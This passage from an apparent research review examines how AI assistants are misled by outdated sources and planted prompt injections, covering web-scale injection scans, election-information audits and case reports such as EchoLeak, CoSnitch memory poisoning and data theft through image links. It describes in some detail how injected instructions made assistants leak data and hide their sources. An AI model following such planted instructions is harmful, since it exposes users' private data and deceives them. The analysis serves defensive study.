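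Chanda and colleagues reason that when their system was wrong, no cited source could have supported its answer. On this view, a physician who reads carefully enough can always find the flaw. An outdated guideline is an exception because it does support the wrong answer. A physician who read it carefully would fall in the column of the table where only 35% kept their right answer.

The outdated 2024 page also has an omission, as it carries no notice that a newer rule has replaced it. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, observes that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is missing. A caseworker may also remember the old figure, so it might surprise her less than an invented one would.

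However, outdated answers may sometimes mislead fewer readers than invented ones. Many readers will know that a well-publicised change has made an old answer wrong, but they may not notice an invented detail on an obscure subject. No published trial seems to have compared the two kinds of error. The experiment with dermatology questions could not have done so because the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so physicians had little indication of how old a source was. Chanda and colleagues propose a further trial that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, merely match their topic, or contradict them. Adding genuine but superseded passages, with and without an end date, would show which kind of error misleads more readers.

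Real services often don't give users this information. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) examined four AI search services and found that only Anthropic's reported when it had fetched each page. With the other three, even the researchers could not confidently tell whether an answer was stale or wrong for another reason. However, a fetch date would help the claimant no more than an indexing date would.

### When warnings and human review help

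Warnings about particular answers improved physicians' scores in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, derived from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). No group received error-free advice, so we can't tell from this trial how much of the damage from the errors the warnings undid.

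In an earlier experiment on choosing products, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) found that people relied too much on a language model's wrong answers. Highlighting doubtful claims in colour helped them spot errors substantially more often.

Warnings do harm when they make people distrust correct answers too. In Li and Aral's experiment, colour highlighting that showed how certain each statement was reduced trust by 0.157 points on average, even when it marked well-supported statements as well as doubtful ones. The caseworkers in Los Angeles already ignored a lot of good advice, so a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" could cause more wrong decisions than it prevents.

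It is hard to know when to warn users about an outdated page. A traffic light based on other models would probably stay green if those models had learned the old rule or read the same page. A model's own confidence is no better guide, since Ouyang and colleagues found that models were often confidently wrong when they received only outdated passages. A warning based on a recorded validity period would avoid this problem, but none of these trials tested such a warning or the effect of displaying a document's date.

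Human review can catch many errors when the reviewer has another way to know the truth. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor reviewing a note of her own consultation remembers what the patient said, but a caseworker reviewing an answer about the income limit may not know the correct limit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. In that case, asking the caseworker to approve each answer would add little protection. A separate list of current rates, kept by someone responsible for updating it, would help her more.

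## Measurements on the open web and of deployed assistants

In the laboratory experiments, researchers chose the documents. To learn how common planted instructions are in practice, they have to search the web, and to learn how often real products give wrong or outdated answers, they have to query those products from outside.

### Counting planted instructions

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). A program found 27,860 matches for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". More than half were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. After checking by hand, the researchers kept 12,075 instructions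 on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

That is about 8 pages in a million. The paper's headline figure is higher, at roughly 15,300 instructions on 11,700 pages, because it includes 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. Those came from searches specifically for pages with the phrases, so they help to describe planted instructions but not to estimate how common they are.

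An assistant that picked five web pages at random for each question would receive a page with a planted instruction about once in 25,000 questions. Retrievers don't pick pages at random, so the actual rate depends on which sites they return. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, which probably appear in search results more often than obscure ones. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates, even when they were popular.

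The instructions also last. Two-thirds of the pages for which the researchers could find a copy from a year earlier already contained one then.

### What the instructions are for

Few of the people who plant instructions seem to be trying to steal anything. The table covers all 15,387 instructions, some of which have more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
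| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal information | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Most of these instructions come from website owners who object to AI companies collecting their pages. The most common wording instructs the model to return random numbers. More than 2,000 instructions are meant to protect personal information, so on the open web, people use this technique to defend privacy far more often than to violate it. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine targeted the system's own instructions and four targeted secrets such as access keys. One of the 13 instructed the model to email its prompt.

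The 1,521 promotional instructions matter more for people who rely on an assistant's answers. Some call for a positive review. Others, on 540 pages of a single host, tell the model to treat the page as authoritative and trust no other source. If such a page goes out of date, a model that follows this instruction will ignore the page that corrects it. Another 48 promote job candidates, and one of these tells the model to give the candidate full marks and take five points from everybody else, which would harm applicants who have never seen the document.

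About 70% of the instructions are in places that browsers do not display, such as comments in the page's code or the headers that a server sends before the page. Site owners hid many of the rest, for example by giving the text the same colour as the background. Someone who checks a cited page in a browser would therefore usually not see the instructions.

### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different planted instructions, using the pages that contained them. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

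Models obeyed 3.9% of the time when they received only the page's text and 1.1% when they received its full code, which shows that an instruction is hidden. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, 8%. A RAG system that strips pages to plain text before splitting them into chunks discards those warning signs. It also discards the headers, which contained about half of all the instructions, and so keeps many instructions from reaching the model. If the 100 samples included instructions from headers, the 3.9% understates how often models obey the instructions they receive.

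Larger models followed the planted instructions less often, and the two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed them in 5 of 800 runs. When models received the complete server response, they followed the instructions only 0.2% of the time, partly because more than a quarter of these runs failed, mostly due to overlong input. In six cases, a model identified the planted instruction as an attack but still followed it.

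These rates are far below those of many laboratory attacks, in which researchers optimise the text against a chosen target. By contrast, a site owner who asks for the word "cabbage" five million times probably hasn't tested the request on a model. The runs also tested only summarisation, with no tools to misuse and no private data to leak.

### What other scans found

Google's security teams searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. They too began with suspicious phrases, then used the Gemini model to assess whether each passage belonged naturally to its page, and people reviewed the results. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and requests that AI agents stay away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Some site owners asked AI tools to include useful context in their summaries, which Google considers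 benign.

Google found few attempts to steal data, and those were crude, with no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. But instructions in its malicious category, which covers theft and the destruction of files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no totals, so the rise could represent a few dozen pages or several thousand.

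Both scans found that theft is rare, but both relied on known phrases and the same archive, so they could miss the same attacks. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found tell the model to abandon its task. This figure is weak evidence about attackers in general, because the search was largely for phrases of that kind. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o followed instructions most often when they looked like office work, and a request to forward a document to a colleague needn't contain any suspicious phrase. The search also misses text in images, most instructions in other languages, and pages that show an instruction only to AI visitors.

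Scans for injected instructions miss planted falsehoods, because these contain no instructions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) cites NPR reporting that campaigns and political influence operations now write content in the hope that chatbots will repeat it.

Other security companies have published examples rather than counts. Khodayari and colleagues mention a Palo Alto Networks report on disguised instructions found in the company's own monitoring data, which gives no estimate of how common they are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers Google's scan and a report by the security company Forcepoint, describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up with 'traps'" for AI agents, though at 8 pages in a million they are rare.

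### Why a mailbox is different

A low rate of planted instructions on the web gives little reassurance to someone whose assistant reads private files. Suppose a caseworker's mailbox holds 100,000 messages and an attacker sends one more with a planted instruction. The share of planted text is about 10 in a million, roughly the same as on the web. But the attacker has written that email for this caseworker, perhaps to match a question she asks every week, and the retriever may return it each time she asks. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, the size of the corpus had no visible effect on whether a planted text reached the top five results.

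Attackers' incentives also differ between web pages and email. Someone who sends an email knows whose mailbox it will enter, while someone who writes a web page does not know which assistant will read it or whether that assistant can reach anything worth stealing. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attacker may be able to influence Gemini through a user's emails, files and other data sources even if the user types nothing. Common Crawl contains no mailboxes, shared drives or pages behind a login, so a scan of it cannot measure the attacks that would expose the most private data.

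Third-party content on ordinary websites is an intermediate case. Site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Another 18% were in material supplied by outsiders, such as job postings, and about 2% were in comments and other user posts. A benefits office that lets claimants upload documents also accepts text from outsiders, even if its staff check every page they publish.

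### Voting information in the 2026 midterms

Researchers audit deployed assistants by asking several products the same questions and comparing the answers with official sources. Voting rules suit this method because, much like the rules on benefits, they are definite, differ between states and change often.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The nonprofit reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter,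 for example into missing a deadline.

The choice of product mattered more than the question. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. A rate of one in three is high enough to cancel the benefit of asking. With the figures from the trial of dermatology advice by Chanda and colleagues, advice that appears well cited starts to reduce accuracy at an error rate of about 33%. (Voters may know more or less about deadlines than doctors know about skin disease, so this is only a rough comparison.)

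Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the method when McQue reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, a company spokesman said that the researchers had used the developer interface for part of the test, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had internally compared answers from the two interfaces and found them similar.

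The objection is reasonable in principle, because a company can tell its public chatbot to search official sites, while a developer's version may lack that instruction. Whether this explains Claude's results depends on the internal comparison. The objection wouldn't apply to Copilot. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, responded that it had improved its election answers.

The published figures do not separate outdated facts from other errors. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The wrong dates may have come from an old page or a page about another election, or Claude may have generated them without a source. A voter who relied on them could miss the deadline whatever the cause, but each cause needs a different remedy.

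### Outdated rules as a separate category

One audit does distinguish outdated answers from other wrong answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. It asked 15 questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search switched on. It counted an answer as outdated if the answer presented a previous election's arrangements or a recently changed law as current, and as inaccurate if it was wrong in some other way.

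In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. Old information therefore accounted for about half of the plainly wrong answers. These are some of the rules that the models got wrong:

| State | Rule the models gave | Rule for the 2026 election |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Voters have five business days to resolve a mismatched signature | Five calendar days |
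| Arizona | The primary is on 4 August | 21 July |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a notary or a voter registered in the state | Any US citizen aged 18 or over |
| Pennsylvania | A missing or wrong date on the envelope can invalidate a postal ballot | A date error alone cannot |

Some outdated rules do more harm than others. A Pennsylvania voter who believes the old rule will take more care over the date, which does no harm. In Arizona, the old rule gave voters five business days after the election, and the new one gives them five calendar days. After the election on Tuesday 3 November, the deadline was therefore Sunday 8 November instead of Tuesday 10 November. A voter who followed the old rule and came on Monday would have been too late to save her ballot.

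Five of the six models gave the old Arizona deadline. Deleting the old version would not be a safe fix, because the shorter period replaces it only for elections from 2024 to 2026, and the longer period may apply again afterwards.

GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 84% and the other four models between 61% and 66%. With 150 English answers per model, the margin of error is about eight percentage points for the lower scores, so the ranking of those four is uncertain. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied most on old information, which affected 20% of its English answers. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, an outdated document overturned 26% of GPT-5.5's correct answers about law. That result is compatible with the model's 89% score here, because every question in that experiment came with an outdated document, whereas a search often returns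 a current one.

De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or faced legal challenges, so their 6% is probably higher than the national rate of outdated answers. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through a developer interface, so Anthropic's objection applies to this audit too.

### Old pages or old memory?

An outdated answer can come from a page that the system retrieved or from what the model learned in training. An auditor who sees only the answer cannot always tell which. De la Fuente and colleagues used the differences between models as a clue. In Arizona, even the best model was right and complete only 70% of the time, and the worst did not score much lower, which suggests to them that current information was hard for any system to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%. Some models evidently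 could find and apply the rules there, so the other models' failures probably had more to do with the models than with the available information.

Some errors seem to come from the model relying on its training instead of search results. DeepSeek described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers, an error that a search for current rules should have corrected. Answers without any citation, for which the model had probably not searched, were also much worse. Only about a third of them were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were.

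Citing official sites did not guarantee accuracy. The two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, with 95% of its citations going to government pages, and Gemini, with only 38%. Official sites also keep old pages, and de la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to look for outdated PDFs and pages left over from earlier elections.

A question's phrasing can also affect whether the answer includes the current rule. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 a ballot without it can still count if the signature matches. When asked about this directly, the models mentioned the signature alternative in 10 of 12 answers. When asked three broader questions about postal voting, they mentioned the number in only 9 of 36 answers, and explained the alternative in 4 of those. Similarly, a claimant who asks generally how to apply might not learn of an exception that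 the assistant could have found.

### Why the audits disagree

Published error rates for election questions range from zero to more than a third, mostly because the audits asked and counted different things:

| Audit | When | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | An outdated or inaccurate fact in an answer on how to vote | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | An outdated or inaccurate answer, in English | 12% |
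| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | A verifiable factual error | 8.2% for ChatGPT, 6.9% for Google |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports the Forum AI figure. The study covered four chatbots and more than 3,100 questions on the news, and 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Because the figure combines these three kinds of failure, an operator can learn little from it about outdated pages.

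States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers twice and found no factual errors in the second round of 402 responses. But partway through that round, Google stopped writing answers to many election questions and returned only lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. All 79 responses in one of the three test conditions were lists of links, as were many in another.

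ChatGPT's improvement is more convincing because it still wrote full answers. But it gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor in 88.9% of cases, mostly because of Arizona, where candidates were still registering. A list that was complete last month but lacks this month's candidates is outdated. States United counted such a list as incomplete, so under the audit's definition of an error, an assistant could rely on old pages and still have an error rate of zero.

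States United also cites a study commissioned by *The New York Times* in which between 37% and 56% of answers in Google's AI Overviews, depending on the model, lacked support from the sources they cited. That test would not detect outdated retrieval, because an answer copied faithfully from a superseded page is fully supported by its source.

Older results are little help in judging current products. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that testers in 2024 rated about half of the election answers from five models inaccurate. One answer was that Californians could vote by text message, which has never been true, so the answer was invented rather than outdated.

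### From a wrong answer to a lost vote

No audit has followed the people who received these answers. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day concerned elections or voting, and that most people wanted information, such as how to register. Anthropic gives percentages rather than numbers of users, and some of these people must have checked what they read, so it is impossible to calculate how many missed a deadline because of a chatbot.

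The audits also compare each answer with the correct one, but a voter's alternative may be a search engine that returns the same outdated pages. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) did compare chatbots with search engines. The chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and one expert said that result would delight a teacher whose students had used ordinary search. Voting audits could include the same comparison.

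Elections are probably an easy case. De la Fuente and colleagues note that officials, charities and journalists all publish voting information, which gives a model many sources to draw on. They add that less visible public services get much less attention. A local income limit may appear on just two official pages, one of them out of date. Even on a subject as well covered as elections, answers were worse in Spanish, with 18% outdated or inaccurate, compared with 12% in English.

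Innovating for the Public Good has recorded about 1.57 million citations. Auditors could learn much more from such records if they also saved each cited page when they asked the question and noted the period for which it applied. They could then count how often an assistant repeated an outdated page, ignored a current one, or had no suitable page. They can't reliably reconstruct this information later, because officials may correct the page and most search services do not disclose when they fetched it.

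## Case reports of leaked data and of people misinformed

Case reports come closer to following a failure through to the person it harms than scans, which only count planted texts, or audits, which only count wrong answers. Security researchers trace an attack from the planted text to the stolen data, though normally in a controlled demonstration. In court cases, somebody has lost money or reputation, but the court often never establishes which document, if any, led to the answer.

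### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that they could steal data from it by sending an employee a single email. They named the attack EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it "zero-click" because the employee does not have to click on anything. The employee only has to ask Copilot a question later, in the course of normal work.

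The email contained instructions that Copilot would follow. Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch such instructions before they reached the model, but these were worded like a request to the employee, and the classifier missed them.

The attackers also had to get the email retrieved without knowing what the employee would ask or how Copilot ranked documents. Chang and colleagues later solved this problem by fitting each text to one question. Aim Labs instead wrote a very long email, expecting Copilot to split it into chunks. Each part opened by introducing a guide to a common office subject, such as leave of absence or onboarding, and then repeated the instructions. Every chunk has its own embedding, so one email could match many questions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but does not say how often.

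Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. The attack instructed the model to leak the most sensitive item in its context, which held the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had just retrieved, and details such as the user's name. What leaked therefore depended partly on the employee's question. A question about sick leave might have exposed a medical letter, but other questions might have exposed nothing of value.

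Following the email's instructions, Copilot included in its answer an image whose address contained the stolen text. Browsers request images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to send the data. Two Microsoft defenses failed to prevent this. Copilot filtered links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter did not catch an uncommon way of writing a link. The browser would load images only from an approved list of sites, but the list included a Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, so one of Microsoft's own servers forwarded the data to the attacker.

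The email also contained an instruction not to mention it. Copilot left it out of the sources it cited, so an employee who checked every citation would have found no trace of the attack.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had nothing to install, according to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). The flaw became public on 11 June. Its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), carries two severity scores out of 10, a 9.3 from Microsoft and a 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. These scores don't measure how often anyone would try the attack. Both organisations rated the attack as easy to carry out and the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft's score also accounts for damage beyond the faulty component and an attacker's ability to tamper with some data.

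No victims are known. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers, but does not explain how Microsoft checked. The catalogue entry lists exploitation as "none", but that assessment was made three days after publication.

Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data theft from an AI system in production, but similar attacks had been reported before. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports a flaw from February 2024 in the same product, Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. There too, a planted email made Copilot fetch sensitive information from the inbox, but Copilot then hid it in a link that the user had to click, a step whose removal was EchoLeak's main advance.

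A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and open a web address that included their contents. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the request came from the agent's servers rather than the user's computer, so the browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after learning of it. This too was a demonstration, with no known victims.

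### A bank transfer of two cents

An attacker can get text into somebody's private records with a bank transfer. bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an assistant in its app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe sending €0.02 to an account with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked for recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description with the rest of the record. It then showed the customer a false request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank.

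Here the attacker needed little effort to get the planted text retrieved, because a request for recent transactions returns a transfer simply because it is recent. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, by contrast, the planted text had to outscore thousands of genuine documents. If a caseworker asked for a claimant's latest correspondence, a new letter from an outsider would likewise be retrieved even if it did not resemble the question.

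The bank's filters recognised crude injections, but this one looked like ordinary transaction data until the model acted on it. No data left the bank in the demonstration, and a customer would have lost something only by obeying the request. But the message appeared inside the bank's own app and could refer to real payments, which makes it more believable than most phishing emails. Vissers and Van hamme report no victims, and they confirmed with bunq that the fix worked. They give no success rate, and their account also advertises their company, Blue41.

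### Files that users upload

In two other cases from 2026, the victim brought in the planted text. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack on Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks with the user's permissions. In the demonstration, the user uploaded a skill, a file of reusable instructions like those people find online. Five of its 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent collected links that let anyone who has them download the user's files. It put these links into image addresses in a Teams message to the user, and opening the message sent them to the attacker.

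Cowork is supposed to ask permission before it sends a message, but it made an exception for messages to the user. That exception allowed data to leak because a message can load images from someone else's server. The attack worked in all five trials. PromptArmor also ran it with Claude Opus 4.7, which leaked more documents because it searched for recent ones more thoroughly than the models Cowork had chosen automatically.

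This case is weaker evidence about RAG than EchoLeak. The model is supposed to follow skills, so the user had trusted the wrong instructions; the model had not mistaken a document for an instruction. PromptArmor writes that an attacker could use a web page or a connected data source equally well, but it demonstrated only the attack through a skill. It presented the problem as a risk in the product's design rather than a specific bug, and advised administrators to restrict what users can open and download. It mentions no victims. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports that Microsoft had fixed a separate flaw in Cowork by 19 August 2026, in which a skill contained malicious code instead of malicious sentences.

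The other case involved Rovo, an Atlassian assistant that searches a company's task lists in Jira and its internal documents in Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo add the tickets and documents it finds to a web address and open it, which lets the address's owner read them. A user who returns to the chat sees only sensible suggestions about the tickets.

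PromptArmor found that switching off web search for the whole organisation did not stop the attack, because the setting removed the ability to search the web but not the tool that opens web pages. Nothing checked whether Rovo had composed the address itself. Such a check would have been useful, since an assistant rarely needs to open an address it has just assembled from a company's documents.

PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May and published its findings on 5 August, when the attack still worked. The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a later fix, and presents the failure of the web-search setting as a finding by PromptArmor alone. It also disputes the label "zero-click", because the victim has to upload the file and make a request. Varonis, another security company, had found that attackers could also use a link to give Rovo commands, and Atlassian fixed that flaw on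 8 July. Neither PromptArmor nor Varonis reported any real victims.

### Attacks that begin with a link

Two widely reported attacks on Microsoft's assistants in 2026 needed no planted document to steal data. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address with a command at the end. Copilot treats the command as the user's own request, searches the mailbox, and sends what it finds to the attacker through an image address.

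SearchLeak shows how much an assistant can disclose once somebody commands it, but not that a document can give the command. An operator would have been vulnerable even with no planted text in the corpus. Varonis lists salary data, acquisition plans and meeting notes among the data at risk. In its example, the attack took the title of an email, which can be serious because titles sometimes contain login codes. Microsoft has patched the flaw, and WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence of attacks when the flaw became known.

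Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a similar link attack on Copilot Personal that could read connected Gmail accounts. One of its three flaws, however, started with a document. The researchers published a web page containing hidden instructions and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary but also saved the attacker's instruction to its permanent memory, where it would apply to every later conversation until the user found and deleted it.

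This may be the most worrying demonstration for people who rely on an assistant's answers. In one example, the researchers used the memory to make Copilot say that a known software flaw posed no risk. A planted page in the benefits office's corpus affects an answer only when the retriever returns it, but an instruction in memory would affect answers even when every retrieved document was genuine, so an auditor who inspected those documents would find nothing wrong with them. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026, and Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used it.

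| Demonstration | Where the instruction was | Result | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from a stranger | Data from Copilot's context sent out | May 2025 |
| bunq | Description of a €0.02 transfer | False login request in the bank's app | By April 2026 |
| Copilot Cowork | Skill uploaded by the user | Download links to the user's files sent out | Presented as a design risk |
| Rovo, file | Document uploaded by the user | Jira and Confluence data sent out | Not by 5 August 2026 |
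| Rovo, link | Web address | Private data sent out | 8 July 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Web address | Title of an email sent out | By June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, link | Web address | Text of emails sent out | 18 August 2026 |
| CoSnitch, memory | Web page the user asked about | Lasting instruction in Copilot's memory | 18 August 2026 |

In nearly all the thefts, a browser or an assistant sent the data out by automatically opening a web address that contained it. The usual fix is to block this route, but that can fail, as EchoLeak worked even though Microsoft had already tried to block it.

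### Exposure without an attacker

A system can also expose private data when it keeps a copy of a document that users are no longer allowed to read. In 2024, the security company Lasso found that Copilot could return material from one of its private GitHub repositories. Lasso had mistakenly left the repository public for a short time, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved a copy during that time. The copy remained available to Copilot even though GitHub now returned "page not found".

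Lasso (2025) then searched for other repositories that had once been public. It extracted more than 20,000, which affected over 16,000 organisations and contained more than 300 keys, passwords and similar secrets. These figures cover everything Copilot could reach, whether or not a stranger took it. Anyone could also have copied the repositories without AI while they were public.

The cached copies resemble outdated documents, except that the permission to show them had expired rather than their content. Similarity scores do not reflect either kind of expiry. If a benefits office accidentally publishes a claimant's letter and deletes the page an hour later, any copy already in someone else's index remains there.

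Microsoft reportedly told Lasso that the problem was low severity and the caching "acceptable". Microsoft removed links to the cached pages from Bing's search results in December 2024, but TechRadar reports that Copilot could still reach the data. Lasso dates Microsoft's restriction of public access to January 2025. Lasso contacted the affected organisations, and its co-founder advised them to replace any exposed keys, which makes the stolen keys useless but does not help with exposed information that cannot be replaced, such as a medical history.

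In a second case, Copilot Chat used emails labelled confidential even where companies had set a policy to keep them out of Copilot's answers. The fault affected emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in a notice of 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

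Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is plausible because the user had written the emails, and no one is known to have suffered a loss. The bug still mattered because it let confidential messages into the context despite a policy meant to keep them out. That policy would limit the damage from a planted instruction, since an attack like EchoLeak takes whatever is in the context.

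According to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's notice do not include the number of customers or emails the bug affected. The Office365ITPros writer, who specializes in the product, had an affected account but did not notice the problem until a reader mentioned it.

### Wrong answers from an airline and a city

The best-known case of a person misled by a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline did not allow claims after travel and refused to pay.

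Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The chatbot's answer had linked to the airline's page on bereavement fares, which stated the rule correctly. Rivers held that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Under this ruling, at least, an operator cannot count on a citation to transfer the risk to the reader. Moffatt could have discovered the error by following the link, unlike the benefits claimant whose link leads to the outdated rule.

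It is not known whether retrieval caused the mistake. PYMNTS describes the policy as fabricated, but an old or misread page could have produced the same answer. The airline did not explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used it in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so it was probably not a RAG system in the current sense. The case is better evidence about who is liable for a chatbot's wrong answer than about what causes one.

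New York City's chatbot for business owners is more like the benefits assistant, because it answered questions about public rules and was meant to draw on the city's web pages. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told businesses they could take a share of their workers' tips, refuse cash, and turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, all of which were illegal. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026, The Markup reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down.

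Outdated pages do not obviously explain these errors, because the city had required landlords to accept vouchers since 2008 and most shops to accept cash since 2020, years before the chatbot existed. The model may have lacked the right page, misinterpreted it, or relied on training data about places where such practices are legal. The Markup's reporters found the mistakes by asking the chatbot questions themselves. No business owner, worker or tenant is publicly known to have lost money because of the mistakes, though a worker who lost tips might never have learned of the chatbot's part in it.

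### False summaries about people

An AI summary can also harm someone who never used it. James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in Illinois over its AI Overviews. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 an overview described him as serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia". He says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. In September 2026 a judge allowed part of the case to proceed, but no court has decided whether his claims are true.

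The series is about Keene befriending a suspected serial killer who is serving a life sentence, so the system may have retrieved an accurate account and confused the two men, though this is only a guess. If it is right, removing false pages or checking dates would not have prevented the error, because the document was neither planted nor outdated. A reader could have found the error by following the citation, but few people do.

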